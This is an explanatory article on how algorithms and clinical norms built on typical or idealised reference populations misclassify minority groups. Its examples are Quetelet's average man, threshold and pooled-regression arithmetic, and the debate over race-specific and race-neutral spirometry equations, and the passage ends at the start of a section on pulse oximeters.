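# Algorithmic bias from averages and idealised norms: how models built on typical or ideal populations misclassify minority groups

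## How a norm drawn from the typical person produces errors for others

Many scores and classifiers assess people by their distance from a norm. A lung test compares a patient's breathing with that of healthy people of similar age and height, and a credit score compares a loan applicant with past borrowers. Algorithmic bias can start with the choice of comparison group. Its members may be the most common people in the data, or someone may have chosen them as ideal, as when a manufacturer tests a device on healthy volunteers. Either way, the norm may not hold for others the tool is later used on. Some of them are then wrongly flagged as ill, risky or suspect, while others have real problems that the tool misses. These errors can occur without prejudice or calculation errors, and people judged others against such norms long before computers.

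### The average man

Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer turned statistician, gave that habit its best-known form in *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, published in French in 1835 and in English in 1842. He imagined an "average man" who had the mean value of every human trait, moral as well as physical. The method came from astronomy, where the average of many slightly different measurements of a star's position is usually closer to the true position than a single measurement. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) recounts how Quetelet applied the same averaging to people and treated the differences between individuals as "error" around a true mean. The analogy is flawed because repeated measurements of a star all estimate one position, while the heights of army recruits belong to different people, so the differences between them are real.

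Quetelet turned the average from a description into an ideal. In the English edition of his book (short title *On Man*), he wrote that if we knew the average man completely, he could serve as a model of perfection, and any departure from his build or state would count as "deformity and disease". Quetelet reasoned that the average man's qualities were balanced between excess and defect, and that virtue too was a mean between extremes, as Aristotle had taught. But a typical trait isn't necessarily a healthy one. If most adults in a town have bad teeth, so does the typical adult. Critics of the time derided the idea, according to *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016), but Quetelet's work later inspired the eugenicists Francis Galton and Karl Pearson. Quetelet's formula relating weight to height became popular a century after his death, as the body mass index.

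In the same book, Quetelet wrote that a doctor could hardly judge a patient without imagining a normal person, since a pulse is "too quick" only in comparison with something. But he warned that general laws about masses "are essentially imperfect when applied to individuals", and that a doctor who meets a patient for the first time will sometimes go wrong "by submitting him to the common rule". He proposed that people learn their own normal values while they were well, so that the doctor could compare the sick patient with the same patient in health. The makers of most scoring tools have no such record, so they use data from other people instead.

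### The basic terms

A child's growth chart can illustrate most of the vocabulary. The children whose heights went into the chart are its *reference population*, the people whose data set what a model or test treats as normal. A *minority group* is any group that makes up a small share of the reference population, which on the chart might be children born two months early. Such a group can be defined by ethnicity, sex, disability, type of household or length of record. If the makers measured only well-fed children without illnesses, they produced an *idealised norm*, a standard taken from people selected as healthy, typical or well documented rather than from everyone the tool will be used on.

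A nurse using the chart refers a child to a specialist if the child falls below a certain line. That line is a *threshold*, the score at which a model's output turns into a decision. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest such rule as a single number, with one decision for everyone above it and the opposite decision for everyone else. Such a rule can make two kinds of error. The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the condition whom the rule flags, here healthy children whom the nurse refers. The *false negative rate* is the share of people with the condition whom the rule misses, here children with a growth disorder whom the nurse sends home.

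The *base rate* is how common the predicted outcome is in a group. The same error rates have different consequences at different base rates. Suppose a nurse refers children using a rule with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 20%. In a clinic where 10 of 1,000 children have a disorder, the nurse refers 8 of those 10 and about 50 healthy children, so roughly one referral in seven is correct. In a clinic where 100 of 1,000 have it, the same rule leads to 80 correct referrals and 45 wrong ones.

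*Calibration* is agreement between predicted and observed frequencies. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on about 20 of every 100 days given a 20% chance of rain. For a measuring device, calibration means matching its readings to a trusted measurement, as when the clinic checks its scales with a known weight. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, or a variable that stands in for group membership. Height can serve as a proxy for how well a child eats, and a surname as a proxy for ethnicity. A bad proxy causes errors of its own. Baumann cites a healthcare algorithm that favoured white patients because its makers used cost as a proxy for need. *Disaggregated evaluation* means reporting mistakes separately for each group, such as each group of children at a clinic, as well as in total. The *worst-group error* is the highest error rate among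 the groups.

### A norm in the wrong place

Suppose that healthy members of a majority, 90% of the population, average 100 on some test, and that healthy members of a minority, the other 10%, average 88. In both groups the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, which means that about two-thirds of people score within 10 points of their group's average. The test's makers take the majority as their reference population and put the threshold at its 5th percentile, the score that 5% of healthy majority members fall below. On a bell curve that point lies 1.645 standard deviations under the mean:

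100 − 1.645 × 10 ≈ 83.6

The cut-off therefore flags 5% of healthy majority members, as its makers intended. For the minority it lies only about 0.445 standard deviations below the average, and 33% of a bell curve lies below that point. One healthy minority member in three gets a false alarm. The rate for all healthy people together is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 33% ≈ 7.8%

A developer who looks only at the overall figure of under 8% may well be satisfied, although a tenth of the population receives about 42% of the false alarms. Real tools can show a similar pattern. *One Size Fits None* (2025) examined three clinical prediction tasks and found that gaps between patient groups were common and that overall metrics often hid them.

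Including the minority in the reference population only partly corrects the error. If the makers sample both groups in their true proportions, 90 to 10, and use the 5th percentile of the combined sample, the cut-off drops to about 81. The false positive rate becomes about 3% in the majority and 24% in the minority, so a healthy minority member is still about eight times as likely to get a false alarm, even though the sample is representative.

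When the minority's healthy average is higher than the majority's, the same mistake leads to missed diagnoses. Suppose that average is 112 and a disease lowers anyone's score by 25 points. Sick majority members then average 75, and sick minority members average 87. The original cut-off, which classes scores below 83.6 as ill, misses about 20% of the sick majority members and about 63% of the sick minority members.

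### One line through two groups

Moving a cut-off cannot repair every mismatch, because the same input can mean different things in different groups. Fitting a single model to such groups produces an error called *aggregation bias*. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) defines it using the conditional distribution p(Y|X), the pattern of outcomes Y among people with the same inputs X, which a one-size-fits-all model assumes is the same in every group. The paper's example is HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complicated ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes, so the same reading may mean different things in different patients.

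A small calculation shows how bad this can get. Let one extra unit of some input raise the outcome by 2 in the majority (90%) and lower it by 1 in the minority (10%), and let the input have the same distribution in both. Someone who fits one straight line to the pooled data by least squares, the standard method, gets the slope b that makes this quantity smallest:

0.9 × (2 − b)² + 0.1 × (−1 − b)²

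The answer is the average of the two slopes, weighted by each group's share:

b = 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.7

The line's slope is off by 0.3 for the majority, but for the minority it is off by 2.7 and has the wrong sign. If the input were the dose of a drug and the outcome were pain relief, the model would predict that higher doses help people whom they actually make worse. This would be hard to detect from the overall fit. With no other noise and the same average outcome in both groups, the line accounts for about 78% of the variation in the whole population, but its squared error within the minority is more than seven times what one would get by guessing that group's average.

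Including equal numbers from each group would not fix this. With a 50:50 split the slope is 0.5, which fits both groups badly and still has the wrong sign for one of them. The slope would turn negative only if the minority made up more than two-thirds of the data. This is why Suresh and Guttag doubt that a single model of diabetes complications would suit any group best, even if the training data represented all groups equally. Adding group membership as an input is also not enough if it only shifts the line up or down, since the slope stays at 1.7. The model has to allow a separate slope for each group.

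Larger models weight groups by their share in much the same way. Training normally reduces the average error over all examples, and *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a paper on the automated scoring of English language learners, writes that average as the sum of each group's error times its share of the data. A group that makes up 3% of the data therefore supplies about 3% of the weight in each adjustment to the model. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) proved that when the minority's part of the total error is small enough, any model that training could settle on is close to one that fits the majority alone, which they call a stereotypical predictor. Training can get close to this predictor early and then move away very slowly, because the remaining corrections are tiny.

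In one experiment, on images with a minority of about 3%, the internal weights of the stereotypical model differed by only 0.6% from those of the model that took account of everybody. Getting from the first model to the second still took 469 more passes through the data on average. A training run usually lasts a few hundred passes in total, so a developer who stops at the usual point may be left with the stereotypical model.

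### When a small share does harm

Being under-represented in the data does not always harm a group. If the slope had been 2 in both groups, the line would have fitted the minority perfectly even if the developer had discarded all of their records. Petersen (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, states that under-representation need not cause worse performance where the relation between inputs and outcomes is similar across groups. Modern models are also flexible enough, in principle, to capture several different relations at once, but Petersen adds that in practice the usual design choices and training methods pull them towards the majority.

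In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) removed a disadvantaged group from the training data of seven public datasets in steps until none of its members were left, then tested the models on unaltered data that still included the group. Their main measure was the gap between groups in the share of actual positives that the model identified, which is the same size as the gap in false negative rates. In six of eight comparisons, removing the group entirely did not widen this gap by a statistically significant amount. For employment predictions from census data, the gap stayed at 5 percentage points throughout.

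There were exceptions large enough to matter. When the training data for an income model contained no women, the gap between men and women grew from 8 points to 21, and on a set of chest X-rays it grew from 1 point to 6. Wrong labels did more damage than missing data. Relabelling just a fifth of the high-earning women as low earners widened the income gap to 21 points, as much as removing every woman had. A steady gap can also be large. The income model's gap between married and unmarried people was 36 points before anyone removed any data.

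Leaving a group out of the training data lowers a model's accuracy on that group in some cases but not in others. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, attribute the difference to how far apart the model places the groups in its internal representation, the set of numbers into which it converts each input before making a prediction. In their cleanest test, a model had to sort red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. Colour is irrelevant to this task, and the model performed about equally well on red digits whether the last stage of training included many of them or none. Whether a digit is above or below 5 is relevant, because the model has to recognise the digit, and accuracy on either range dropped sharply as its share of the data fell. On real images, the effect ranged from none to a loss of almost 10% in accuracy on skin photographs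 from a source missing from the data. Demographic groups generally lay closer together in the representation than groups defined by how the image was taken. That finding depends on coarse categories, so a model's accuracy may not depend on the balance between white and non-white patients but still depend on the balance among the groups that "non-white" combines.

A model can also be less accurate for a group because the available measurements make its members harder to predict. Petersen gives the example of abdominal ultrasound, which yields more distorted images in obese patients; short credit records add noise in a similar way. Better measurements might remove this difficulty, but more records of the same quality will not. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses women's smiles and who reduces the problem by collecting more pictures of women. A co-worker tries the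 same fix on a hiring model that marks women down, but nothing changes because the model learns from unfair human ratings.

### One norm or two

In the earlier example, healthy minority members average 88 on the test. A separate cut-off at their own 5th percentile, about 71.6, lowers their false positive rate from 33% to 5%. Whether this fixes the problem depends on why they average 88.

Whether a group should have its own norm depends on why it differs from the typical population. If the children of one district are shorter than the growth chart predicts because their parents are short and healthy, the shared line sends many healthy children to the specialist, and the district should have its own chart. But if they are short because they do not get enough to eat, a separate chart would treat the effects of hunger as normal, and the nurse would send hungry children home. In the numerical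 example, 28% of the minority score between 71.6 and 83.6. A separate cut-off spares these people a false alarm if the difference in their scores is harmless, but hides the harm done to them if it is not.

We cannot tell from the scores which explanation is right. Both produce the same two bell curves, and a larger sample only estimates those curves more precisely. Restricting the data to "healthy" people does not help either if "healthy" only means not yet diagnosed. Evidence from outside the test can help, such as whether minority members who score 80 later fall ill as often as majority members with the same score. But later illness also depends on treatment and living conditions, which may differ between the groups. The true explanation may also be a mixture. If 5 of the 12 points are harmless and 7 come from deprivation, both cut-offs are wrong. Quetelet never resolved the matter, and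 *On Man* has both a single type for the whole species and a "peculiar constitution" for every race.

Leaving group membership out of a model is, in practice, a choice to apply the shared norm. Some developers also force the model's internal representation to look the same for every group. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that when base rates differ, this must create errors in at least one group. Suppose 30% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and the model has to flag equal shares of both. If it flags 10%, it misses at least two-thirds of the sick people in A. If it flags 30%, at least a fifth of everyone in B gets a false alarm. Any share in between splits the errors between the groups, but their error rates still add up to at least 20 percentage points. It is mathematically possible for all of the errors to fall on one group.

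### Far from the average and from one another

A separate norm is only useful for a group whose members resemble one another. In *We Count*, a talk at a workshop of the web-standards body W3C, Jutta Treviranus argued that disabled people often do not form such a group. Treviranus, who works on inclusive design at OCAD University in Canada, pictures everybody's needs as a starburst of points in a space with many dimensions, one for each way people can differ. About 80% of the points lie in the central fifth of the space, and the rest are scattered over the remainder, though these round numbers are best read as a sketch. Points towards the edge are also further from each other. Treviranus says predictions are accurate in the middle, less accurate further out, and wrong at the edge. University Affairs' *The tyranny of the average* makes the same argument and traces the assumption of an average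 person back to Quetelet.

This weakens the usual test for bias, which compares labelled groups with a default group. According to Treviranus, disabled people share no marker in the data except their distance from the mean. For example, a person whom ordinary noise hurts might be three standard deviations above the mean in sensitivity to sound, and a person who hears almost nothing might be three below. If both have the same label, their average matches the majority's, so comparing averages shows no difference for a model to correct. A separate normal range wide enough to include both would also include nearly everyone else, so it would flag almost nobody.

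Treviranus came to this view through a 2015 test of several models for guiding automated vehicles through intersections. She tested them with the case of a friend who propels a wheelchair backwards, effectively but erratically. Every model would have directed the vehicle to drive on and run the friend over. The developers replied that the models needed more data about people in wheelchairs. After they added that data, Treviranus repeated the test, and the models produced the same decision with greater confidence, because people in wheelchairs usually move forwards. This is a single anecdote, with no count of trials, about technology more than a decade old. But the mechanism is the same as in the pooled fit, this time within a minority group. The friend moves differently from most wheelchair users, so data about typical wheelchair users made the prediction worse.

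*Disability, Bias, and AI* (Whittaker, Alper and colleagues, 2019) likewise describes disabled people as a heterogeneous population, in which even people with the "same" disability live differently depending on their race, class and gender. It also estimates that a billion people, about 15% of humanity, have some disability, so disabled people are a small minority only when each kind of disability is counted separately. The argument is weaker for groups with similar needs, such as people who use the same sign language, who have enough in common for their own model to serve them. For people without such a group, Treviranus has experimented with an approach nicknamed the "lawnmower of justice", which cuts the top off the bell curve in the training data so that being similar to everyone else is no longer an advantage. Treviranus called it a very early model and gave no error rates for it.

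## Lung function tests and the healthy non-smoker

Spirometry is the most common lung function test. The patient takes the deepest possible breath and blows it out as hard and for as long as they can into a spirometer, which records how much air comes out in the first second (FEV1) and in total (the forced vital capacity, or FVC). A low ratio of FEV1 to FVC points to narrowed airways, as in asthma or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but either volume is low, the patient may have small or stiff lungs or weak breathing muscles, and the doctor usually orders more tests.

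### From a breath to a verdict

Breathing out 2.5 litres in the first second would be excellent for a small woman of 85 but alarming for a tall man of 25. Software therefore compares the measurement with a predicted value, the average for healthy people of the same sex, age and height. It expresses the difference as a z-score, the number of standard deviations between the patient and that average. The usual threshold is the 5th percentile of healthy people, a z-score of −1.645, which doctors call the lower limit of normal.

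Some decisions depend instead on the percentage of the predicted value that the patient achieves. The US Department of Veterans Affairs starts paying for lung disability when FEV1 is 80% of predicted or lower. Doctors have used an FEV1 of 30% of predicted to time lung transplants in patients with cystic fibrosis.

A change of norm can change a person's test result even when their lungs have not changed. Quanjer, Stanojevic and colleagues (2012), in *Multi-Ethnic Reference Values for Spirometry for the 3–95 Year Age Range*, give the example of a boy 175 cm tall with an FVC of 4.2 litres. Under two older sets of equations, he has 97% of his predicted volume just before his 18th birthday and 83% on the day itself, because he has moved from a children's norm to an adult one.

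### Who counted as healthy

To replace this patchwork, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of researchers, gathered over 160,000 test records from 72 centres in 33 countries. After exclusions, its reference population was 74,187 people who had never smoked and had no respiratory symptoms. The group the researchers called Caucasian, which included Mexican Americans and North Africans, made up 77.4%. South East Asians made up 11.1%, North East Asians 6.7% and African Americans 4.8%, or 3,545 people. There were no data from sub-Saharan Africa.

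The researchers excluded many records for reasons unrelated to health. French law prohibits recording ethnicity, so they could not use 63,031 French records. Quanjer and colleagues report that they also left out 17,341 records from India, Pakistan, Iran, Oman, the Philippines and South Africa, because those datasets were too small or did not fit with the others. Iranian results, for instance, had a consistently higher ratio of FEV1 to FVC than any other dataset. The norm is thus idealised in two ways, because it describes only people selected as healthy and only populations whose measurements agreed well enough to form a group.

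The health screening was also fairly light. Questions about smoking and symptoms do not show whether someone grew up with polluted air, poor food or untreated chest infections, any of which might leave a person with smaller lungs but no symptoms.

### From race correction to reweighting

African Americans have lower average measured lung volumes than white people of the same age, sex and height. *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea of interpreting the test by race to the 1850s, when people cited such differences as evidence that the races had fundamentally different lungs.

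The simplest method was a fixed "race correction". Laboratories multiplied the value predicted for white patients by 0.88 for Black patients and by 0.94 for Asian patients (Ekström and Mannino, 2022, *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis*). But practice varied, and material published by New York City describes earlier American norms that used separate equations for white, Black and Hispanic patients and a factor of 0.88 for Asian patients.

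GLI's 2012 equations replaced the fixed factors with a separately estimated adjustment for each of the four groups. For everyone else, including people of mixed descent, GLI supplied an "other" equation that averages the four. The 2012 equations lower predicted FEV1 by about 14% for African American women and about 15% for African American men, compared with 12% under the old correction.

GLI Global, introduced in 2022, uses the same data but has no term for race. Simply pooling everyone would have produced a norm close to the white one, since white people supplied over three-quarters of the records. The researchers therefore used inverse probability weighting, which gives each person a weight in inverse proportion to their group's share of the data. With four groups that are each to count for 25%, the weights are roughly:

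white: 0.25 ÷ 0.774 ≈ 0.32

African American: 0.25 ÷ 0.048 ≈ 5.2

One African American participant therefore counts as much as 16 white participants. Giving the groups equal shares is a choice, and those shares don't match the world's population or any hospital's patients. South Asians and sub-Saharan Africans still have a weight of zero.

The name "race-neutral" can also mislead. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025) point out in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* that it refers only to the choice of equation, which no longer depends on the patient's race. The equation itself is still a composite of the groups.

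### One breath, several verdicts

The Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015), a guide for manufacturers, works through the case of a woman aged 39.1 who is 165 cm tall and blows out 2.21 litres in the first second. If she is African American, the logarithm of her predicted value M is

ln M = −9.6987 + 2.1211 × ln(165) − 0.0270 × ln(39.1) − 0.1484 + 0.1105 ≈ 0.995

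so M is about 2.704 litres. The term −0.1484 is the adjustment for African Americans, and 0.1105 is an extra correction for age from a look-up table. The z-score also depends on S, which measures how widely healthy people vary (0.134 here), and on L, which corrects for a lopsided distribution (1.154):

z = ((2.21 ÷ 2.704)^1.154 − 1) ÷ (1.154 × 0.134) ≈ −1.34

This is above −1.645, so her result is normal. The guide does the same calculation for a South East Asian woman and a woman of mixed descent, and its coefficients also give the figures for the remaining groups:

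| 2012 equation | Predicted FEV1 (litres) | Lower limit of normal (litres) | z-score | Verdict on 2.21 litres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.14 | 2.50 | −2.38 | Abnormal |
| North East Asian | 3.09 | 2.47 | −2.32 | Abnormal |
| Other or mixed | 2.92 | 2.32 | −1.95 | Abnormal |
| South East Asian | 2.78 | 2.17 | −1.55 | Normal |
| African American | 2.70 | 2.10 | −1.34 | Normal |

The "other" value of 2.92 litres falls in a gap between two pairs of groups and matches none of their averages, as tends to happen with an average across groups.

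We can estimate her score under GLI Global from the average changes that Moffett and colleagues measured in patients at one American medical centre. Switching to GLI Global lowered the FEV1 z-score of Black patients by 0.43 on average and raised that of white patients by 0.38. The African American woman's score therefore drops from −1.34 to about −1.77, and her result becomes abnormal. The score of a white woman of the same age and height with the same FEV1 rises from −2.38 to about −2.00 and remains abnormal. GLI Global ignores race, so it actually gives both women the same score. The two estimates differ because the changes are averages over patients of many ages and heights, but both are below the limit. Another white woman of the same age and height who blew 2.45 litres would go from −1.78 to about −1.40, and her result would become normal.

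If the 2012 norm for African Americans correctly describes healthy lungs, moving every score down by 0.43 raises their false positive rate for FEV1 from 5% to about 11%. If the 2012 norm for white people is also correct, the upward shift in their scores lowers their rate to about 2%, and some mild disease goes unnoticed. However, if the 2012 norm for African Americans already includes the effects of bad air and poverty, many of the extra 6% flagged have impaired lungs that went undetected under that norm.

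### What changes with the norm

Moffett and colleagues applied both sets of equations to 8,431 patients. With the race-neutral equations, the share with a restrictive pattern, meaning abnormally small lung volumes, rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among white patients. Including changes in severity, the interpretation changed for 30% of Black patients and 24% of white patients. A finding of restriction also requires a low total lung capacity, and the norm for that measurement came only from white people, so even the "race-neutral" result depended partly on a white reference population.

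Researchers have also estimated how switching from the 2012 equations to GLI Global would affect the whole United States, using records of 369,077 people from five American and British cohorts. They based the national projections on a representative American survey. Among the 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79 who could complete the test, the switch might change whether 12.5 million are classified as having a breathing impairment, or which kind they are said to have. Findings of low volume with a normal ratio would rise by 141% among Black people and fall by 69% among white people.

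A lower lung function score helps people in some settings and harms them in others. Disability payments to Black veterans would rise by about $1.1 billion a year, or 17%, while those to white veterans would fall by about $0.5 billion, or 1%. (Race-specific norms also affected compensation in the National Football League's concussion settlement.) But about 754,000 more Black adults would fail the lung standard for firefighters, and about 1.27 million white adults would newly pass it. Most of these people will never apply for the job, so the projection overstates the number of jobs at risk.

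Using race-neutral lung function results would have moved Black and Asian candidates up the 2020 lung transplant waiting list by an average of 21 places, which the researchers estimated would have shortened their wait by 4.3 days. The current allocation score does not use spirometry. In another study, surgeons who saw race-neutral results were less likely to recommend lung cancer surgery for Black patients. This could protect patients whose lungs are too weak for the operation, but it could also deny a cure to patients whose lungs are adequate.

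### Does the new norm find real disease?

One test of a norm is whether its scores predict illness and death. In the five cohorts, the two sets of equations predicted breathlessness, hospital admissions, new asthma and death about equally well. Their C-statistics differed by at most about 0.01. The C-statistic is the probability that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored lower than a randomly chosen person who did not, and it ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. In two groups of smokers, *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea and Quantitative Chest* likewise found no advantage for race-specific equations in modelling breathlessness or the appearance of the lungs on CT scans.

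These results remove one argument for race-specific equations, but they can't show where the threshold should be, because the C-statistic depends only on the order of people's scores. Lowering every Black patient's z-score by 0.43 would put many more of them below the limit, but it would not change their order or the C-statistic for Black patients. At the limit, switching to GLI Global flagged more of the Black participants who had or later developed problems, and also more of those who did not. For white and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both.

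Ekström and Mannino studied 14,123 American adults. Among the Black participants, 9.3% had an abnormal FEV1 by the 2012 norm for African Americans, and 36.9% did by the white norm. Those whose FEV1 was abnormal only by the white norm had a mortality rate 87% higher than Black participants who were normal by both, and were more often breathless.

That is less decisive than it seems, because people between the limits have lower volumes by definition, and lower volumes go with worse health in every group. A more informative comparison from the same study is between Black and white participants above the white limit, who had similarly low rates of breathlessness and death. If smaller volumes were harmless in Black people, the Black participants above that limit should have had unusually good lungs, and perhaps better outcomes than the white participants. Their outcomes were no better, but Black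 Americans have higher death rates for many reasons unrelated to their lungs, which could hide such an advantage. The study's further analysis adjusted only for age, sex and body mass index.

Another approach is to follow the reclassified patients and see whether their lungs deteriorate. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* (Vyas, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 24,662 patients who had at least two tests at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. GLI Global moved 190 of 988 Black patients (19%) from normal to abnormal on FEV1 or FVC, and 3,348 of 22,297 white patients (15%) from abnormal to normal.

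Black patients whose FEV1 was reclassified from normal to abnormal when the norm changed lost 2.06% of it a year, compared with 1.59% for Black patients who were normal under both norms and 1.89% for those who were abnormal under both. White patients whose FEV1 was reclassified from abnormal to normal lost 1.82% a year, close to the 1.97% for White patients who were normal under both norms and below the 2.45% for those who were abnormal under both.

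One would expect this pattern if GLI Global were right in both directions, and the paper's summary describes "accelerated" decline in the reclassified Black patients. But none of these differences was statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients had an FEV1 that changed category, and the plausible range for their yearly loss ran from 0.64% to 3.47%. FVC did not show the same pattern, since reclassified Black patients lost slightly less than those who were normal throughout. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died or dropped out before their decline could be recorded, but they had no data on deaths. The study supports GLI Global only weakly, and the opposite conclusion remains quite possible.

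### Healthy children in The Gambia

The evidence against GLI Global is also limited, but it includes a striking failure. *Impact of race-neutral global reference equations on spirometry interpretation in healthy children* (Nkereuwem, Edem and colleagues, 2024) examined Gambians aged 5 to 18 who had served as the healthy comparison group in a tuberculosis study. None smoked, and none had a recent chest infection or a known chronic lung condition. Of the 91 children, 86 produced usable tests.

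If a norm fits a healthy group, the group's average z-score should be about 0, and about 5% of the group should fall below the limit for any one measurement. Under GLI Global, the children's average FEV1 score was −1.62, so the typical healthy child was almost exactly at the limit of normal, and about 53% had an abnormal result. The 2012 equation for African Americans fit better, with an average of −0.91, but it still classed far too many of the children as abnormal (27%). The equation for North East Asians produced abnormal results in 83%.

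With only 86 children from one region, these percentages are imprecise, but chance alone could not explain a rate of 53% where 5% was expected. The low scores are harder to interpret, because the children's lung function may have been lower than it would have been in better conditions. A third of them were exposed to other people's tobacco smoke at home, and Nkereuwem and colleagues list poor nutrition and other environmental exposures among the likely contributors to differences in lung function. Even so, a doctor who accepted the GLI Global result without question would send about half of these healthy children for more tests, in a country where those tests would compete for resources with the care of sick children.

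The failure of the African American equation also matters for the argument over race. Nkereuwem and colleagues cite a study in which the race-specific equations did classify healthy children of several ethnic groups in London as normal. A norm for Black people in the United States evidently does not fit Black people everywhere, whether because of ancestry, living conditions or both.

### A norm that drifts with age

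GLI Global also has a statistical problem, separate from how one interprets racial differences. Graham, Marcoux and colleagues (2025) compared the predictions of the two sets of equations across the age range in *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*. For women of average height, GLI Global predicts a higher FVC after age 78 than any of the four group equations from 2012. The same happens for men after age 91. An average of four numbers cannot be larger than all four, so there must be an error in the fitting.

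Graham and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. Each group has a single weight for each sex, which balances the groups over the whole age range but not at any particular age. White people made up an especially large share of the youngest and oldest participants, and there were no North East Asian children under ten. The weighted sample therefore becomes whiter as adults get older, and white participants had the largest lungs.

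In a simplified example, two groups each lose 30 ml of lung volume a year, and one group always has 500 ml more than the other. If the larger-lunged group's share of the sample rises from 50% at age 60 to 70% at age 80, the pooled average falls by 500 ml over those 20 years instead of 600 ml. The pooled curve then shows a loss of 25 ml a year, although both groups lose 30 ml.

Between the ages of 65 and 95, the yearly loss of FVC, as a percentage of the predicted value, is 35% smaller for women and 26% smaller for men under GLI Global than under the 2012 equations. An older patient who is ageing normally will therefore seem to be getting worse. A child who is growing normally will seem to be improving, because the predicted FVC is nearly the same as the prediction for white children until about age eight in boys and ten in girls, and then grows too slowly. Small numbers also distort the weights.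 The weight of North East Asian men spikes between the ages of 90 and 95 because of one man, who counted for as much as 18 white men.

The Massachusetts cohort may show this effect. GLI Global should make white patients look healthier, but it moved 22 of them from normal to abnormal. Their average age was almost 88. The match is imperfect because 19 of the 22 were men, and Graham and colleagues found a stronger effect in women.

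Their remedy is to use the 2012 "other" equation for everyone. It also ignores race, but it averages the four groups' curves after fitting them separately, so a changing mix of ages cannot distort the result. This would correct the drift but not settle the larger dispute. Moffett and colleagues found that the "other" equation also increases the number of Black patients classified as impaired, and the Gambian children's average FEV1 score under it was −1.58, hardly better than under GLI Global.

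### Why average volumes differ

As with the growth chart, the choice between a shared norm and a separate one depends on why the averages differ. People who favour race-specific equations, or at least doubt the new ones, think that much of the difference is harmless and that GLI Global therefore labels healthy people as ill. Standing height is a rough guide to chest size, and Graham and colleagues argue that the relation between height and lung volume varies with ancestry. Ekström and Mannino, who favour a common norm, acknowledge genetic studies in which people with more African ancestry had lower spirometry values even after adjustment for socioeconomic status, access to health care and major environmental exposures.

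Moffett and colleagues, by contrast, regard race as a social category and racial differences in health as the result of racism and discrimination. On this view, a separate norm hides the damage and may keep a Black patient from getting treatment or compensation.

Neither account easily explains all the evidence. If body build were the main explanation, measuring it better should make the equations much more precise, but *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, which introduced GLI Global, found that adding sitting height made them only slightly more precise. The results of the genetic studies are hard to explain by living conditions alone, unless the adjustments missed a lot. A mixture of the two seems most likely, in proportions that nobody has measured and that probably differ between Atlanta and The Gambia. In that case both norms are inaccurate, and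 the choice between them depends partly on whether a missed diagnosis or a false alarm does more harm.

Doctors can depend less on any norm by comparing patients with their own earlier results, much as Quetelet proposed. Nkereuwem and colleagues recommend looking at trends over time alongside a clinical examination. Under the 2012 equations, the expected yearly loss of FVC as a percentage of the predicted value was the same in all four groups, so a doctor could recognise an unusually fast decline without knowing the patient's race. However, comparison with earlier results does not help with a first test, or with someone whose lungs stopped growing properly in childhood.

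### Guidance and adoption

In 2023, the American Thoracic Society advised clinicians to stop considering race and ethnicity when they interpret spirometry and to use the GLI Global equations instead (*ATS Publishes Official Statement on Race, Ethnicity and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*). The European Respiratory Society endorsed the statement. The statement, *Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation (2023)*, warns that the effects of the change are uncertain and could include harms. The Global Lung Function Initiative advises users to consider a person's symptoms and medical history before basing clinical, employment or insurance decisions on the new equations. The American Medical Association's guides to rating permanent impairment have also moved away from using race in lung tests, according to Mass General Brigham's *Efforts Underway to End Race-Based Lung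 Function Assessments*.

Teaching hospitals have adopted race-neutral methods fairly quickly. Six months after the recommendation, 66% of 47 institutions had switched, according to a survey of division directors cited in *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*. In that paper's own national survey, most respondents used race-neutral equations and only 9% recommended race-specific ones, which most clinicians in a 2021 survey had preferred. The national survey's respondents were mainly academic lung specialists, so the results provide little information about small clinics. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, note that an online risk calculator can change overnight, while new spirometry equations require investment in laboratories.

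The effect of switching reference equations also depends on which ones a laboratory used before and whom it serves. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* reports results from Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta, where most of the patients studied were Black. Moving from the hospital's older norms to GLI equations changed the pattern of results in over 40% of lung function studies. With the GLI equations, nearly 75% of the studies showed at least one abnormality.

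## Pulse oximeters calibrated on healthy volunteers

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on the fingertip, that estimates oxygen saturation, the percentage of haemoglobin in arterial blood that is carrying oxygen. Most healthy people have a saturation of 95% or more. Doctors and nurses use the reading to decide who needs extra oxygen, a hospital bed or certain drugs. Like the norms for lung tests, the device depends on data from healthy people. Nobody can measure how large a patient's lungs should have been, but a laboratory can measure true saturation in a sample of arterial blood, so an oximeter's errors are much easier to establish.

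### From light to a percentage

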